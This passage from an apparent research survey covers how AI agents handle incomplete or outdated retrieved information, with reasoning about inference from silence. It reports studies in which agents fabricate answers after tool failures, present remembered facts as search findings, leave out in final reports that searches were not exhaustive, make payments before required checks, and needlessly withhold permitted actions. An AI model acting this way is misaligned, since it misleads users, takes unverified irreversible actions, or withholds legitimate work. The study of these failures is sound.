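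In other cases, the current law took effect after the events. For example, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order is unlawful, because the exception that now allows this for certain traffic offences took effect only in August 2017. A system that retrieves the current statute will supply an exception that did not yet exist.

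The researchers compared models that were given no text, models that could search the web, and models that received only the provisions in force on the relevant date. For the last group, a program extracted the date from the question and used it to filter a database of old and new versions. The model then selected provisions from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the share of fully correct outcomes on questions about a single provision.

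| Model | Law that applies | No text | Web search | Law of the right date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than its training | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than its training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older than current law | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older than current law | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older than current law | 37% | 40% | 44% |

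Filtering by date gave the best result for every model. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers tested some of the questions without the filter. Web search was less reliable, and its outcomes for events before late October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its outcomes for later events. The other conditions had no significant gap between older and later events, which suggests that the search tools mostly returned recent versions of the law.

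The "no text" column probably understates what the models knew, because they were told to answer only from the provided legal texts, although there were none, and to refuse if the information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of its 115 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of 113. However, many questions have a yes-or-no outcome, which a model can guess. Without text, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of outcomes right, but the grading model never gave its reasoning full marks. With the law from the right date, 46% of ChatGPT-5.1's answers earned full marks for reasoning.

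Even a model that has been told how the law changed can apply the wrong version. In another CALRK-Bench task, the model reads a summary of a ruling and a description of a later legal change. It then chooses when the offence and the trial could have taken place for a court to reach a similar result. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was right in 76.7% of cases that the newer law governed and 49.3% of those that the older law governed. With minimal reasoning, it was right in 5.3% of the older-law cases.

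### Is law different from medicine?

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues argue that models are especially prone to trust misleading sources in law. They tested seven models on 1,127 questions about how one European Union act affects another, such as by repealing or extending it, and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models answered from memory, with helpful text, and with text the researchers altered to mislead them.

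Helpful text raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 70.5% to 97.5% in law, but only from 86.9% to 89.7% in medicine. The larger gain in law is unsurprising, because each legal question was about two particular documents and the helpful text was those documents.

The results with altered text are less clear than the paper's conclusion, because which field is more vulnerable seems to depend on the model. GPT-OSS 120B scored much lower in law (13.4%) than in medicine (54.8%), but four of the seven models scored lower in medicine. Compared with answering from memory, five of the seven also lost more accuracy in medicine than in law. Gemini, for example, lost 68.1 points in medicine and 56.5 in law.

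The altered texts were also false rather than incomplete. Some gave the wrong date for a law, and others changed the conditions of an exception, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a text leaves an exception out.

Prior and colleagues cite a medical parallel to their own work, in which Vladika and colleagues tested eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence emerged. The models often gave the outdated answer, which is a failure of memory. A medical version of Kannan's experiment would instead give the model accurate treatment guidance that omits a contraindication (a condition that makes the treatment unsafe), then describe a patient who has that condition. It would also need the two controls that the hearsay study lacked: reference answers that depend on the contraindication, and a comparison in which the model reads the complete guidance.

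## How do search agents act on missing or cut-off results?

A model given only a statute has to supply any missing exception from memory. A search agent can look for the exception, but only if it notices that something is missing, and its tools often don't indicate this.

### How tools hide gaps

A database can report success even when a search has failed, just as a retriever returns passages even when none contains the answer. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four queries to one vendor's database, filtering records by job seniority and company size, and the server reported success each time. With the seniority "vp" and the size range "51,200", it returned 28,417 results. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned none, because the vendor does not use that term. Still using "vp" but with the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with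 no size filter, so the server had evidently ignored the filter.

Other tools return only the first page of a long result. The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, may then shorten that page further. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines a harness that kept only the first 6,000 characters of each tool result. Over 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. One field in the shortened results reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, and another in only 4.7%.

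An agent can usually ask for the next page of a shortened result, but *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) found no such request in its logs of coding agents. The agents went straight on to their next step. Some may already have had what they needed, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

Agents handle a failure much better when the tool reports it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently made up an answer in between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool. Faults that returned partial data led to the most fabrication, up to 38%, while after outright denials agents mostly admitted that they had failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates failures that come with an error message from those that are marked as successes but contain empty or shortened data. That distinction accounted for almost all the variation in how models responded.

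These results suggest a simple remedy for search, which is to have the tool report when it has found nothing useful.

### When a search tool reports that it found nothing

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this remedy on seven agents, using 557 questions (257 from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA) and a keyword search over 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question once with the full collection and again after a filter had removed the articles that answered it and any other passage containing the answer. The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that agents saw in the second condition and found the answer in none of them, so a correct answer in that condition could come only from memory.

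The agents could search up to eight times and could answer "unknown". When a question had no answer in the collection, the tool returned either its usual top passages or one of five messages:

- a bare code meaning "no result"
- an empty list
- an explanation, which added to the code that the search had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information
- a directive, which added to the explanation that the agent should consider another query or answer "unknown"
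- a soft warning, which came with the usual passages and cautioned that they might be irrelevant

The tool's description did not tell the agents to expect these messages. The researchers used the answer key to trigger them, so the tool never returned a refusal by mistake. In another condition, the tool worked as usual, but the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) included one extra sentence telling the agent to answer "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer.

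The table shows what four of the agents did with the Natural Questions that had no answer in the collection. "Refusal" means the message with the explanation. The rows do not add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer, including 29% of Sonnet 5.5's runs with ordinary search.

| Agent | Condition | Abstained | Wrong | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary search | 21.4% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
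| | Refusal | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| | Extra instruction | 33.5% | 59.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordinary search | 15.6% | 50.6% | 14.8% |
| | Refusal | 34.2% | 37.4% | 17.1% |
| | Extra instruction | 24.9% | 48.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ordinary search | 0.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| | Refusal | 1.6% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
| | Extra instruction | 11.3% | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary search | 0.4% | 52.9% | 41.6% |
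| | Refusal | 2.7% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| | Extra instruction | 21.4% | 50.6% | 22.2% |

With ordinary search, every agent gave many wrong answers, and 65% of these copied words from an irrelevant passage. The refusal nearly eliminated wrong answers from Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B. Haiku 4.5 abstained less consistently, on 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of the Natural Questions. On average across these three models and both question sets, the refusal raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The extra instruction raised abstention only to 32.3%.

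The wording of the message also affected abstention. Across the same three models, abstention averaged 29.2% with the soft warning, about 79% with the bare code or the empty list, 83.7% with the explanation and 92.5% with the directive. The soft warning probably failed because the models could still copy from the irrelevant passages. The directive doubled Haiku's abstention on Natural Questions, to 69.6%, without giving further information about the search, so Haiku apparently needed mainly an instruction on how to handle a failed search.

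When the tool refused their searches, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost never abstained. They answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. Opus 5.5 received no refusal in 12% of its Natural Questions runs and 18% of its HotpotQA runs. Since the tool refused every search on these questions, Opus 5.5 must have answered in those runs without searching.

The refusal may even have helped Opus 5.5 use its memory. On Natural Questions, its correct answers rose from 41.6% to 46.3% and its wrong answers fell from 52.9% to 46.3%. The changes on HotpotQA were in the same direction but smaller. One explanation is that the refusal replaced irrelevant passages that would otherwise have kept the model from using what it knew, as such passages did in the experiments on suppression.

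Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, responded worst. Its training rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, so answering "unknown" was never rewarded. After refusals it searched more but abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius is the father of Laertes. That is true in *Hamlet*, so the model probably remembered the fact and presented it as a search result.

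A real search tool has no answer key, so it needs a detector to judge whether the answer is missing, and that detector has the same weaknesses as the detectors of insufficient text described earlier. With Qwen3-8B, a detector based on search scores triggered a refusal in only 16% of the Natural Questions runs in which the answer was missing. A stricter detector, which used a language model as a judge, triggered a refusal in 61% of those runs, but also in 28% of the runs in which the answer was available.

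### The correct answers that Opus 5.5 withheld

The extra instruction raised Opus 5.5's abstention rate on Natural Questions by 21 percentage points, but its wrong answers fell by only 2.3 points, while its correct ones fell by 19.4. If it had chosen at random which answers to withhold, wrong answers would have fallen by about 12 points and correct ones by about 10. Of the answers it still gave, the share that were correct therefore fell from 44% to 30%.

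The model was instructed to abstain when the search results lacked evidence, however sure it was of the answer. It was not asked to judge which of its answers were reliable, so this behavior doesn't necessarily show that it is unable to do so. None of these questions had evidence in the results, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have abstained every time and lost all its correct answers.

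The model followed the instruction only in part, probably because irrelevant passages can look like evidence. If a passage names a plausible but wrong person, the model may treat it as support and answer. If the model recalls the right person but no passage mentions them, it can detect the lack of support and abstain. The instruction would then remove mostly correct answers, even if the model estimates its own reliability well. Chandradevan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

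The totals could also include opposite changes that partly cancel out. With the instruction, Opus 5.5 searched about four times per question instead of 2.3. The extra results may have turned some correct answers into wrong ones, while the model withheld other answers that would have been wrong.

The effect was weaker for Opus 5.5 on HotpotQA, where it lost 12.3 points of correct answers and 5.7 of wrong ones. Sonnet 5.5 lost slightly more wrong answers than correct ones on Natural Questions (5.0 points against 3.9), and clearly more on HotpotQA (7.4 against 2.6). So the pattern is not general, even among recent Claude models. But when Opus 5.5 answers "unknown" under such an instruction, that is a poor sign that it would have been wrong.

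The scoring overstates the number of wrong answers. A program counted an answer as correct only if it contained an accepted reference answer, so it marked correct answers wrong when they were worded differently. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore treat the wrong-answer rates as upper limits. They argue that comparisons between conditions are unaffected, but this is true only if the instruction did not change how the model phrased its answers.

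Whether a model should answer from memory after a failed search depends on what its users need, which is covered in the section on good judgment. None of the conditions asked the model to answer and say that it was answering from memory. This would have kept the correct answers while warning readers that answers from memory might be wrong.

### Taking the first results for all of them

A shortened list is harder to notice than a failed search because everything in it is relevant. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 simulated office tasks involving a calendar, an inbox and customer records. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of them. One remaining error was trusting an incomplete search. Many of the search tools return at most five results, a limit stated in their descriptions. When a calendar search returned five events, a model sometimes assumed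 there were no others instead of narrowing the search and trying again.

Styles and Miller call these errors occasional but do not count them. Still, the models had been told about the limit, and getting exactly five results was a strong hint that they had reached it.

In other tasks, being more careful would not have helped the agent. Some required it to assign work to whoever had the fewest tasks, but the task search also stopped at five results and no tool could list the staff. For the new version of the benchmark, the researchers raised that search's limit to 200.

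Agents also create gaps when they read only part of a collection. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document that met a condition, such as every medical paper reporting a particular drug reaction. The ten collections ranged from about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, and about 5% of each collection matched. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in the Codex harness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code. Each model completed 100 runs on random halves of the collections.

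| Agent | Matching documents found | Share of returned documents that matched | Tokens used, relative to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 |

The Codex agents used far too few tokens to have read the whole collection. They typically read a small sample, wrote a program with rules for spotting matches, and applied it to the rest. Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among dozens of copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, though on some tasks it also filtered the documents by keyword first. Reading every document does not require a frontier model, since a simple program that had the cheaper GPT-6-Luna do so found 80.8% of the matches.

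Rules work badly when a match depends on meaning. In one task, the agent had to find statements contradicted by an accompanying passage. GPT-6.1-Sol received text from fewer than 1% of the 290,956 documents and found 18% of the contradictions. In another, GPT-6-Astra had to find false claims about Wikipedia articles. Its program marked every unreviewed claim as "not refuted", with a stated confidence between 0.72 and 0.9. The agent missed 404 false claims, 269 of which never reached the model.

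In 184 of 200 runs, the Codex agents' final message never acknowledged that the search had not been exhaustive. In one of the exceptions, the agent said it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records, which is the kind of statement a user would need. Opus 5.5 missed less than the Codex agents but gave more warnings. It acknowledged in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete, and mentioned a lesser limitation in another 27.

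The Codex agents had written the rules themselves, so no limit was hidden from them, and they could have counted how many documents they had read. However, their instructions were to write their answers to a file and did not include reporting on coverage. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the models from those of their harnesses, because no model ran in both harnesses.

Agents may also fail to mention limits in their tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, observes that an agent generally reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not mention that a result might have been cut short.

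### Acting without a necessary fact

A user can question an incomplete answer, but a payment or a deletion may be impossible to undo. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. In one example, an agent is asked to refund a duplicate charge. Before paying, it has to confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge does not count, even if the amounts match.

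The benchmark has 656 cases and was used to test five models in two harnesses each. In the cases that called for a single action, 37.0–66.9% of the agents that acted did so before completing the required checks. Agents that completed the checks first nearly always carried out the action correctly (93.2–100% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations).

The agents could usually recognise a justified action when they had all the evidence. On the same 100 cases, three combinations judged a proposed action correctly 95–99% of the time when the researchers supplied the evidence, but succeeded only 28–52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act on their own. Gathering evidence was probably much of the difficulty, though the agents also had to work out the details of the action.

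In a further experiment, the researchers took 43 cases and withheld from each one record that the decision depended on. This lowered the rate of action by 37–45 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each still acted in 23 cases, and GLM-5.2 in 20. In 65 of these 66 runs, the agent had queried the tool that would normally have supplied the record, though this does not prove that it noticed the record was missing before it acted.

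The researchers then tried several changes to the prompt. The table shows how many of the 43 cases ended in an action while the record was still missing.

| Prompt | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Relevant tool results supplied together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| User claims that the record is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

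The general warning made no clear difference. The agents acted least often when the user claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, although an agent that believed the claim would have acted more often. The claim may have drawn attention to the specific missing record, which the general warning did not do. Lin and colleagues conclude only that agents respond more to a conflicting claim than to missing evidence alone.

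### Do agents use a tool that could fill the gap?

The agents in that experiment had no way to recover the record. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to recover missing information. It has 300 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair have the same request and tools but differ in a fact that determines whether the action is permitted. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The approver's limit is $30,000 in the prohibited version and $50,000 in the permitted one. The researchers can remove the limit from every ordinary tool result, so the two versions look the same to the agent. All the remaining information is true.

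Pairing the tasks prevents an agent from doing well by always refusing or always paying. In some runs, the agent also had an audit tool that returned all the missing facts on request. An agent handled a pair correctly if it consulted the audit tool in both versions, then completed the permitted action but not the prohibited one. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Prohibited action, all facts available | Prohibited action, facts omitted | Used audit tool | Acted before using it | Handled both versions correctly |
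|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 83.4% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 48.4% | 7.0% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 91.7% | 0.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 73.6% | 5.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.3% | 97.3% | 16.3% | 72.0% | 3.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75.7% | 88.3% | 1.7% | 74.7% | 0.0% |

The "facts omitted" column overstates how often a single omission does harm, because it counts a task if the agent took the prohibited action under any of the many omissions the researchers tried. Averaged over those omissions, GPT-6-Luna acted wrongly 7.9% of the time and Haiku 5.5 did so 15.7% of the time. Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash both took the prohibited action in about three-quarters of tasks even with all the facts, so missing facts were not their main problem.

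Use of the audit tool ranged from 1.7% to 91.7%. With the same omissions, making the tool available reduced the share of tasks with a prohibited action for all ten models, by 45.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 0.7 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

GPT-6-Luna used the audit tool often and rarely took a prohibited action, but it sometimes held back from permitted actions even after getting the facts. In one case, the tool showed that an invoice was unpaid, and the model also had information that an earlier payment had been reversed, so it was allowed to pay. Instead, it requested confirmation of the supplier's name. The omissions alone do not explain this caution, because the model completed only 51.0% of the permitted tasks when it had all the facts from the start.

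Qwen3-14B had the opposite problem. With the audit tool available, it completed 94.7% of the permitted tasks, but it both completed the task and recovered the missing facts in only 15.4%. Most of its successes were therefore lucky, since it would have acted the same way if the action had been prohibited.

To limit costs, the researchers tested only the fast versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, so the two companies' larger models may behave differently. The audit tool was also unusually convenient because one valid query returned every missing fact. An agent in an ordinary workplace would have to work out which fact was missing and where to find it.

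### Having tools report how complete a result is

In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang (2026) argues that tools should report what they have left out. Even a perfect model can't detect that a list is incomplete if the tool doesn't report it. Only the database can determine whether a page limit cut off the result, so it should record that when it runs the query.

In Zhang's example, a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a particular account in March. The database finds 343 but returns its default page of 100 rows. Under the proposal, it would attach a description to the page giving the number of rows delivered, the exact total if known, any approximation and the version of the data it read. A program could then check statements against that description:

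- "343 accounts were reachable" is certain.
- "100 accounts were reachable" is false.
- "No reachable account was in Ohio" is unsupported, even if no Ohio account appears on the page, because 243 rows are missing.

The same reasoning gives limits for a count. Suppose that 12 of the 100 rows meet some further condition. The missing rows might all meet it, or none of them might, so:

rows found ≤ true count ≤ rows found + (total − rows delivered)

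The true count is therefore between 12 and 12 + (343 − 100) = 255. If the database gives no total, the agent can conclude only that there are at least 12. The agent would have to carry these limits into every later step. Otherwise, it could filter the page, count the 12 rows and report 12 as the exact count.

Zhang also argues that informing the agent is not enough, and that a separate program should block any claim the description does not support. The experiments on agents give this some support. The WorkBench models had information about the five-result limit and still made mistakes, and the soft warning in the search study had little effect.

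But blocking works only if the check behind it is good. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of suspicious results. When the judge's verdict served as advice, 71.7% of answers remained wrong, compared with 70.8% when the verdict was used to block answers.

The method proposed there, SilentGuard, checks the results for contradictions. For example, the number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't should add up to the total. This check could expose the ignored size filter in the vendor's database. If the server also ignored the opposite filter, it would return 160,884 records both times, and the two counts would add up to twice the total. In a test with a 25% fault rate, SilentGuard answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without protection.

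Completeness reports would be harder to produce for text search than for databases. A database can count the rows that match a query, although counting can be slow because the database may have to keep scanning long after it has filled the first page of results. A search engine ranks passages by relevance and has no exact total to report. It could estimate what share of the best matches it had found, but even a good estimate would not show whether the agent had searched the right collection.

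## What can be inferred from a source's silence?

Most sources come with no report on how complete they are, so a reader has to judge what an omission means. Suppose a model remembers a fact and retrieves a page on the subject that doesn't mention it. The omission may be a reason to doubt the fact, even though the page doesn't contradict it. How strong a reason it is depends mainly on the source's coverage, the probability that it would have stated the fact if the fact were true.

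*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) uses an example from a Sherlock Holmes story. A racehorse disappears at night and the dog in the stable doesn't bark, so Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor. The inference works because the dog would very probably have barked at a stranger, and it would be much weaker if the dog rarely barked.

### The formula

Let p be the probability of the fact before the reader consults the source, and let c be the source's coverage. Assume for now that the source never states the fact when it is false. There are then two ways for the source to be silent. Either the fact is true and the source omits it, which has probability p(1 − c), or the fact is false, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that the fact is true, given the silence, is the first divided by the sum of both:

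probability after silence = p(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If a model remembers 1,000 claims with p = 0.9, we expect 900 to be true and 100 to be false. A source with a coverage of 0.5 states 450 of the true claims and omits the other 450, along with all 100 false ones. Of the 550 omitted claims, 450 are true, so silence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.82. A source with a coverage of 0.95 omits only 45 true claims along with the 100 false ones, so its silence lowers the probability to 45/145, or 0.31.

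| Probability before | After silence, c = 0.1 | After silence, c = 0.5 | After silence, c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The more certain the model is, the more complete a source has to be before its silence should change the model's mind. Silence makes a fact more likely false than true only if c is greater than 2 − 1/p. For p = 0.9 that means a coverage above 0.89, and for p = 0.99 a coverage of about 0.99. (A source that states a rival answer needs a different calculation, which the next section covers.)

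The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false but often close to true. If finding a statement of a fact would raise the fact's probability, failing to find one must lower it, because the original probability is a weighted average of the two possible updated probabilities. The change may be tiny, as in Sober's main example, the fossil record. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms probably existed, but few organisms leave fossils and people have found only some of those. Failing to find an intermediate fossil is therefore weak evidence against a shared ancestor. If a source has a 0.01 chance of stating a fact when it is true and no chance when it is false, its silence lowers a probability of 0.9 only to 0.899.

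### Several silent sources

When several sources are silent, the calculation is easier with odds, which are the probability that a fact is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent silent source multiplies the odds by 1 − c, where c is its coverage. For example, a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Five independent silent sources, each with a coverage of 0.5, halve the odds five times to 0.28 to 1, or a probability of 0.22.

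If the five sources are copies of one text, the odds halve only once and the probability stays at 0.82. Search results often include copies, such as when five news sites print the same agency report.

Sources can also be dependent even if nobody has copied anything. Suppose there is an even chance that a court has banned newspapers from naming a suspect. Every newspaper will print the name if there is no ban, and none will if there is one. Each newspaper has its own reporters and a coverage of 0.5, but silence from five of them still leaves the probability at 0.82. How much silence lowers the probability depends on how likely all the sources are to be silent together if the fact is true. That likelihood is 0.03 for the five independent sources and 0.5 for the newspapers.

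### How historians estimate coverage

Historians call this kind of inference the argument from silence. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's method, which estimates coverage by multiplying three probabilities: that an author noticed the event, that the author recorded it, and that the record survived and is known to historians today.

The product can be low even if each step is fairly likely. Suppose a historian starts with a probability of 0.5 that an event did not happen. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the coverage is 0.73 and silence raises the historian's probability to 0.79. If each step has a probability of 0.67, the coverage is only 0.30 and silence raises it to only 0.59.

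Milstead applies the method to an argument by Walter Richard Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. J. B. Lightfoot objected at the time that this argument relies on the silence of two writers. For a mention to reach later historians, Papias had to notice the Gospels' standing and record it in a text that survived until Eusebius could read it, and Eusebius then had to do the same. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.95, the argument raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 0.5 to 0.79. If each has a probability of 0.6, the increase is only to about 0.51.

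Retrieved text also reaches a model through several steps. Someone has to write the fact on a page, the collection has to include that page, the search has to return it, and the excerpt has to keep the right sentence. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the coverage is 0.66, and silence lowers a probability of 0.9 only to 0.76. The coverage that matters is that of the text the model receives, even if the full page is thorough.

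### A news item, a register and five search results

Coverage depends on the fact as well as the source. A short news item about a fire at a furniture factory would rarely include the year the factory opened, so the coverage of that fact might be 0.05. A model that is 90% sure of the year should remain almost exactly as sure after reading an item that omits it. The item would nearly always mention deaths, however, so the coverage of that fact might be 0.95. If the probability that someone died was 0.3 before reading, the item's silence lowers it to 0.02.

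The time of publication matters too, because an item that appears ten minutes after the fire may omit deaths that nobody has discovered yet. Goldberg (2011) examines the everyday form of this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* and calls it a coverage-supported inference. Someone concludes that a thing has not happened because the sources they rely on for such news have not reported it. The "by now" matters because the inference is weak if those sources have not had time to report.

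A model can also draw inferences from gaps in its own memory. If it has no record of a large earthquake in a capital city, it can infer that none happened before its training data ended, because the training text would almost certainly have mentioned one. It can't infer whether one happened last week, because its training data ended before then.

Absence from an official register that claims to be complete is strong evidence. If a model is 90% sure that an electrician has a licence, and the national register lists 99% of licensed electricians, the electrician's absence from the register should lower that probability to about 8%.

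Database designers often go further and treat the coverage as exactly 1. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this the closed-world assumption. Under it, the system treats a statement as false if it can't be proved from the database. Reiter's example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a user can conclude that it does not. Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open.

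One of Reiter's databases has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and records that a and b teach student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, an open-world system returns nobody, because no entry states that any teacher does not teach B. A closed-world system returns c and d, because it treats missing entries as false. An open-world system could return the same answer if the database listed every teacher-student pair that does not occur, but such negative facts usually far outnumber the positive ones.

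Reiter warns that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the subject. The assumption can also produce a contradiction. If the records state that Ana or Ben has the key, without specifying which, the system can't prove that Ana has it and can't prove that Ben has it. It therefore concludes that neither does, which contradicts the records. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a large class of databases that contain no such either-or statements. Ordinary prose contains many of them, so the assumption is much less safe for retrieved text.

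Even a register that claims to be complete may cover only one country and one date, so it would not list an electrician who qualified yesterday or who holds a foreign licence. Likewise, in the conference test by Min and colleagues, the complete index of the main track did not list papers in the other tracks.

A search page cut off at five results can include anywhere from almost none to almost all of the matches. Suppose a user asks whether the pharmacy on their street opens on Sundays, the model remembers with 90% confidence that it does, and the pharmacy is not among the five results. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the way the tool chose those results.

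| How the tool chose the five results | Coverage | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from 20 open pharmacies | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| At random from 6 open pharmacies | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| The nearest to the user, with rare errors | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| The first in the alphabet, for a pharmacy whose name starts with W | Near 0 | About 0.90 |

If the tool can return up to five results but returns only three, it has probably not cut any off, so the results have the same coverage as the underlying database. An agent that mistakes the first page of results for the whole list in effect assumes that the coverage is 1.

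### Why readers find a message in an omission

People constantly draw conclusions from silence, usually without deliberate reasoning. In an example from eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Pragmatics*, Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo answers, "He fed the cat." Aya infers that Raj did not clean the litterbox, although Bo never said so.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice explains such inferences by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require. A listener who expects Bo to follow this maxim will assume that Bo would have mentioned the litterbox if Raj had cleaned it. In the formula's terms, the listener therefore has reason to think that coverage is high.

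But an omission can mean different things. Grice imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and mentions only that the pupil's English is excellent and attendance regular. The teacher must know how good the pupil is at philosophy, and knows that the employer wants to hear about it. A teacher who did not want to cooperate would have had no reason to write at all. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to say so in writing.

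In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." This answer is also less informative than the traveller needs. But here the traveller concludes that the speaker does not know the town, because a more exact answer would have broken Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence. The traveller cannot infer anything from the omission about which town it is.

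Grice's account also suggests why the same habit can mislead readers of retrieved text. The maxim applies to the purposes of a particular exchange, and whoever wrote a web page was not talking with the user. The page about the Eiffel Tower's ticket prices and queues was meant to help visitors plan a day out. They didn't need the opening date for that, so its absence implies nothing about the date. The library leaflet is different because it is meant to explain renewals, which includes the rule about reserved books. A reader who infers from the omission that no such rule exists is reasoning sensibly but reaches a false conclusion.

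### When gaps carry no information

Statisticians face a similar question when a dataset has gaps. Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that most articles on missing values ignored the process that caused the gaps. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when analysts can safely ignore it. The central condition is that the data are missing at random, which means, roughly, that given the observed data, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value.

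Suppose a survey asks people for their age and income, and some leave the income blank. If older people skip the question more often, but people of the same age skip it equally often whatever they earn, the incomes are missing at random. An analyst can correct for the gaps by comparing people of the same age. If people skip the question because their income is high, the incomes are not missing at random, and an estimate that ignores the reason will be too low.

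The silence formula describes data that are not missing at random. The source sometimes states the fact when it is true and never when it is false, so silence depends on the answer. But some sources would also break their silence if the fact were false, by denying it. Let d be the probability of that. The formula then becomes:

probability after silence = p(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If the editor of a hotel table writes "yes" or "no" in the swimming pool column and leaves it blank for hotels not yet checked, an entry is equally likely whether or not the hotel has a pool (c = d). A blank cell then leaves the probability of a pool unchanged. If the editor only adds a tick for a pool, hotels without one never get an entry (d = 0), so a blank cell makes a pool less likely. The blank cells look the same in both tables, so a reader has to know how the editor filled in the column to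 interpret them.

### Where the formula breaks down

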